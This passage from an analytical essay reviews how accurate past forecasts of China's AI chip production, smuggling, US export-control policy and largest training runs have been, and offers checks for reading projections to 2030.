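McGuire applies a similar test to his own projection. He writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. The increase is measured from Huawei's 2025 production of 800,000 chips, not from the 4 million in his aggressive case for 2027, which equals 2% of Nvidia's output. A hundredfold increase would therefore mean 80 million chips, twenty times the aggressive case, or 40% of Nvidia's output.

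### Limits of the test

The test relies on a handful of forecasts, and 4 and 50 are among the largest errors. They are not typical, but nobody knows whether they are close to the worst possible.

The forecasts also depend on each other. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, takes its figures for Huawei in 2026 and 2027 from an analysis that matches McGuire's. Europe 2031 relies on Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, and Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for CXMT's capacity. If SemiAnalysis is wrong about CXMT, several projections that seem to confirm each other could all be wrong. The estimates of actual outcomes used to check the forecasts often come from the same few organisations.

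Definitions differ too. The Commerce Department's error could be much smaller than fourfold if its forecast left out Ascends with foreign dies.

The longer horizon is probably the most serious problem. The Commerce Department made its fourfold error in the middle of the year it was forecasting, while a projection for 2030 looks four years ahead. IFP's forecast of Chinese chip production was too low by a factor of 2 after about a year. Suppose forecasters make an error of that size every year. If the direction varies at random, the typical error after four years is a factor of 2^√4, or 4. If the direction is always the same, the error is a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A 16-fold error would overturn Epoch AI's optimistic comparison for 2030, though that comparison already assumes a lot of good luck for China.

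Past forecasts have mostly been too low for Huawei's output and for smuggling, and have tended to be too high for legal Nvidia sales, as with the H200. Projections for 2030 may err in the same directions, so there is more reason to raise their figures for Chinese production than those for licensed imports.

### Which kinds of claim have done best?

The kinds of claim in these projections have very different records. The order below is a judgement based on few cases, especially for smuggling.

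| Kind of claim | Record so far | Use for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more compute | No clear miss | Fairly reliable |
| Ratio of total compute | Usually within a factor of 2, one or two years ahead | Good for the rough size of the gap |
| Number of chips | Several errors of 3 to 4 times | Only with a wide range |
| Illicit supply | One detailed forecast, about 50 times too low | Very weak, but sales now set an upper limit |
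| Government policy | Several forecasts wrong about the direction | Better as a condition than as a prediction |
| Model capability inferred from compute | Lags much shorter than expected | Weakest |

Ratios do better than chip counts partly because errors on the two sides can cancel out, as they partly did in IFP's forecasts for 2026. Similarly, McGuire's two cases for 2026 differed by a million chips, but both put Huawei's output at 2% to 4% of Nvidia's.

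Policy forecasts have failed quickly. In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* said the chip controls would clearly be loosened. Nine months later, Washington issued stricter rules. The article also argued that AI progress had stalled, but the best US score on Epoch AI's index rose from 154 at the end of 2025 to 174 in November 2026. McGuire, who opposes looser controls, was also wrong about policy. He called China's refusal to import H20s "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", but Beijing later refused most H200s too.

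Even accurate information about a policy can mislead. According to a Reuters headline of 19 November 2026, listed by CFR, Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, but Nvidia's revenue suggests that it sold far fewer.

Projections of capability deserve the least trust because even exact figures for compute would have implied a lag of about two years, but the measured lag was four to seven months. One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that even US companies use only a fraction of their chips to train leading models, so a country with far fewer chips can still train competitive ones. RAND expects the chip shortage to do more harm by limiting how widely China can use AI and how many approaches its companies can try.

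The AI Futures Project predicted that China would lag by three to six months through 2028, and that has held up well so far. But it expected China to keep up partly by pooling most of its chips in one national project from 2026, and there is no public sign of that. The forecast may have been right for the wrong reason, which makes it less useful for 2030.

Anthropic's paper describes a US lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 if Washington tightens the controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and near parity if it doesn't. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and wants the stricter policy. Its scenarios also rely on the two least reliable kinds of claim, which are predictions of what governments will do and estimates of how much compute affects capability.

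### Why the largest training run is harder to project

None of these projections gives a figure in FLOP for China's largest training run in 2030, though for some purposes that figure would matter more than the national total. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States had about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, but argues that this ratio matters less than whether China can gather enough of its chips for one developer.

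A national total adds up the purchases of many companies. If one buys less than expected, another may buy more, and the total changes little. The largest run depends on one decision by one company, so errors don't average out. It also depends on several factors besides the total. Suppose we knew that China would have exactly 10 million H100e in 2030. The ranges below are only illustrative, but none of the values is far-fetched:

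| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of China's chips that one developer controls | 5% | 30% | 6 |
| Share of those chips used for the run | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 9 months | 3 |
| Training compute | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 180 |

The low result is about three times the compute of Doubao-pro, China's largest well-supported run so far. The high result is nearly 30 times that of Grok 4. The national total is the same in both cases, so the whole range comes from how companies use the chips.

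One large purchase could change the record. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at one site in Inner Mongolia. The chips would equal about 80,000 H100e, less than 1% of the official target for 2030, and would hardly change China's share of world compute. But they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months, as could Huawei's Horinger site, which is about as large.

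Dean's estimate of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025 was about 10% too low, but his forecast for the largest training run was further off. He expected the leading US company to finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by May 2025, and the largest known run by then, Grok 3, was less than half that size. He also forecast that the share of the world's compute that China devotes to advanced AI would rise from 2% to 12% by the end of 2027, while China's total share stayed the same. Nearly all of that rise would come from a decision to pool chips, which cannot be predicted from chip production figures.

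### How to read a projection

A few checks catch most of the problems:

- Find out what the ratio compares. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's newest chips at less than 1% of its US competitors' computing capacity, while Epoch AI's figure is 3.8%. The two are compatible, because the lower figure covers only 750,000 Ascends and compares them with all US competitors.
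- Don't confuse self-sufficiency with strength. Morgan Stanley expects China to supply 76% of its own AI chips by 2030, according to Index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*. China could reach that figure simply by importing less. The bank expects the whole Chinese market to be worth $51 billion that year, less than half of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.
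- Look for permissions that the projection takes for granted. In October 2026 ServerNews reported a forecast that China's rented foreign compute would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. Within weeks, BIS moved to restrict those rentals.
- Divide the two sides to see how large an error would reverse the conclusion, then compare it with past errors in the same kind of claim.
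- Treat a statement about future models as a separate forecast, even if the compute figures behind it are good.

### Have the limits on China changed?

Defenders of the current projections can argue that the old errors no longer apply. The Commerce Department's forecast failed largely because outsiders had trouble counting Huawei's foreign stockpiles. The memory stockpile is running out, and the HBM ban makes another that large unlikely. Future production will depend more on Chinese factories, which take years to build and need machines whose sales outsiders can partly track. The speed of each chip should also matter more by 2028, and Huawei publishes the speeds it plans to reach.

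This is a good reason to expect smaller errors in forecasts of Huawei's output, but forecasters have misjudged a new limit before. Patel and colleagues correctly identified memory as the main constraint for 2026, but did not expect Huawei to avoid it with a chip that needs no high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei might find a similar way around the next shortage, for example by putting less memory beside each processor, as Nvidia is considering for its own chips. Epoch AI notes that this could make SMIC's supply of processor dies the main limit again. The 1% projection for 2028 could then prove several times too low, but Huawei would need a hundredfold gain to match Nvidia.
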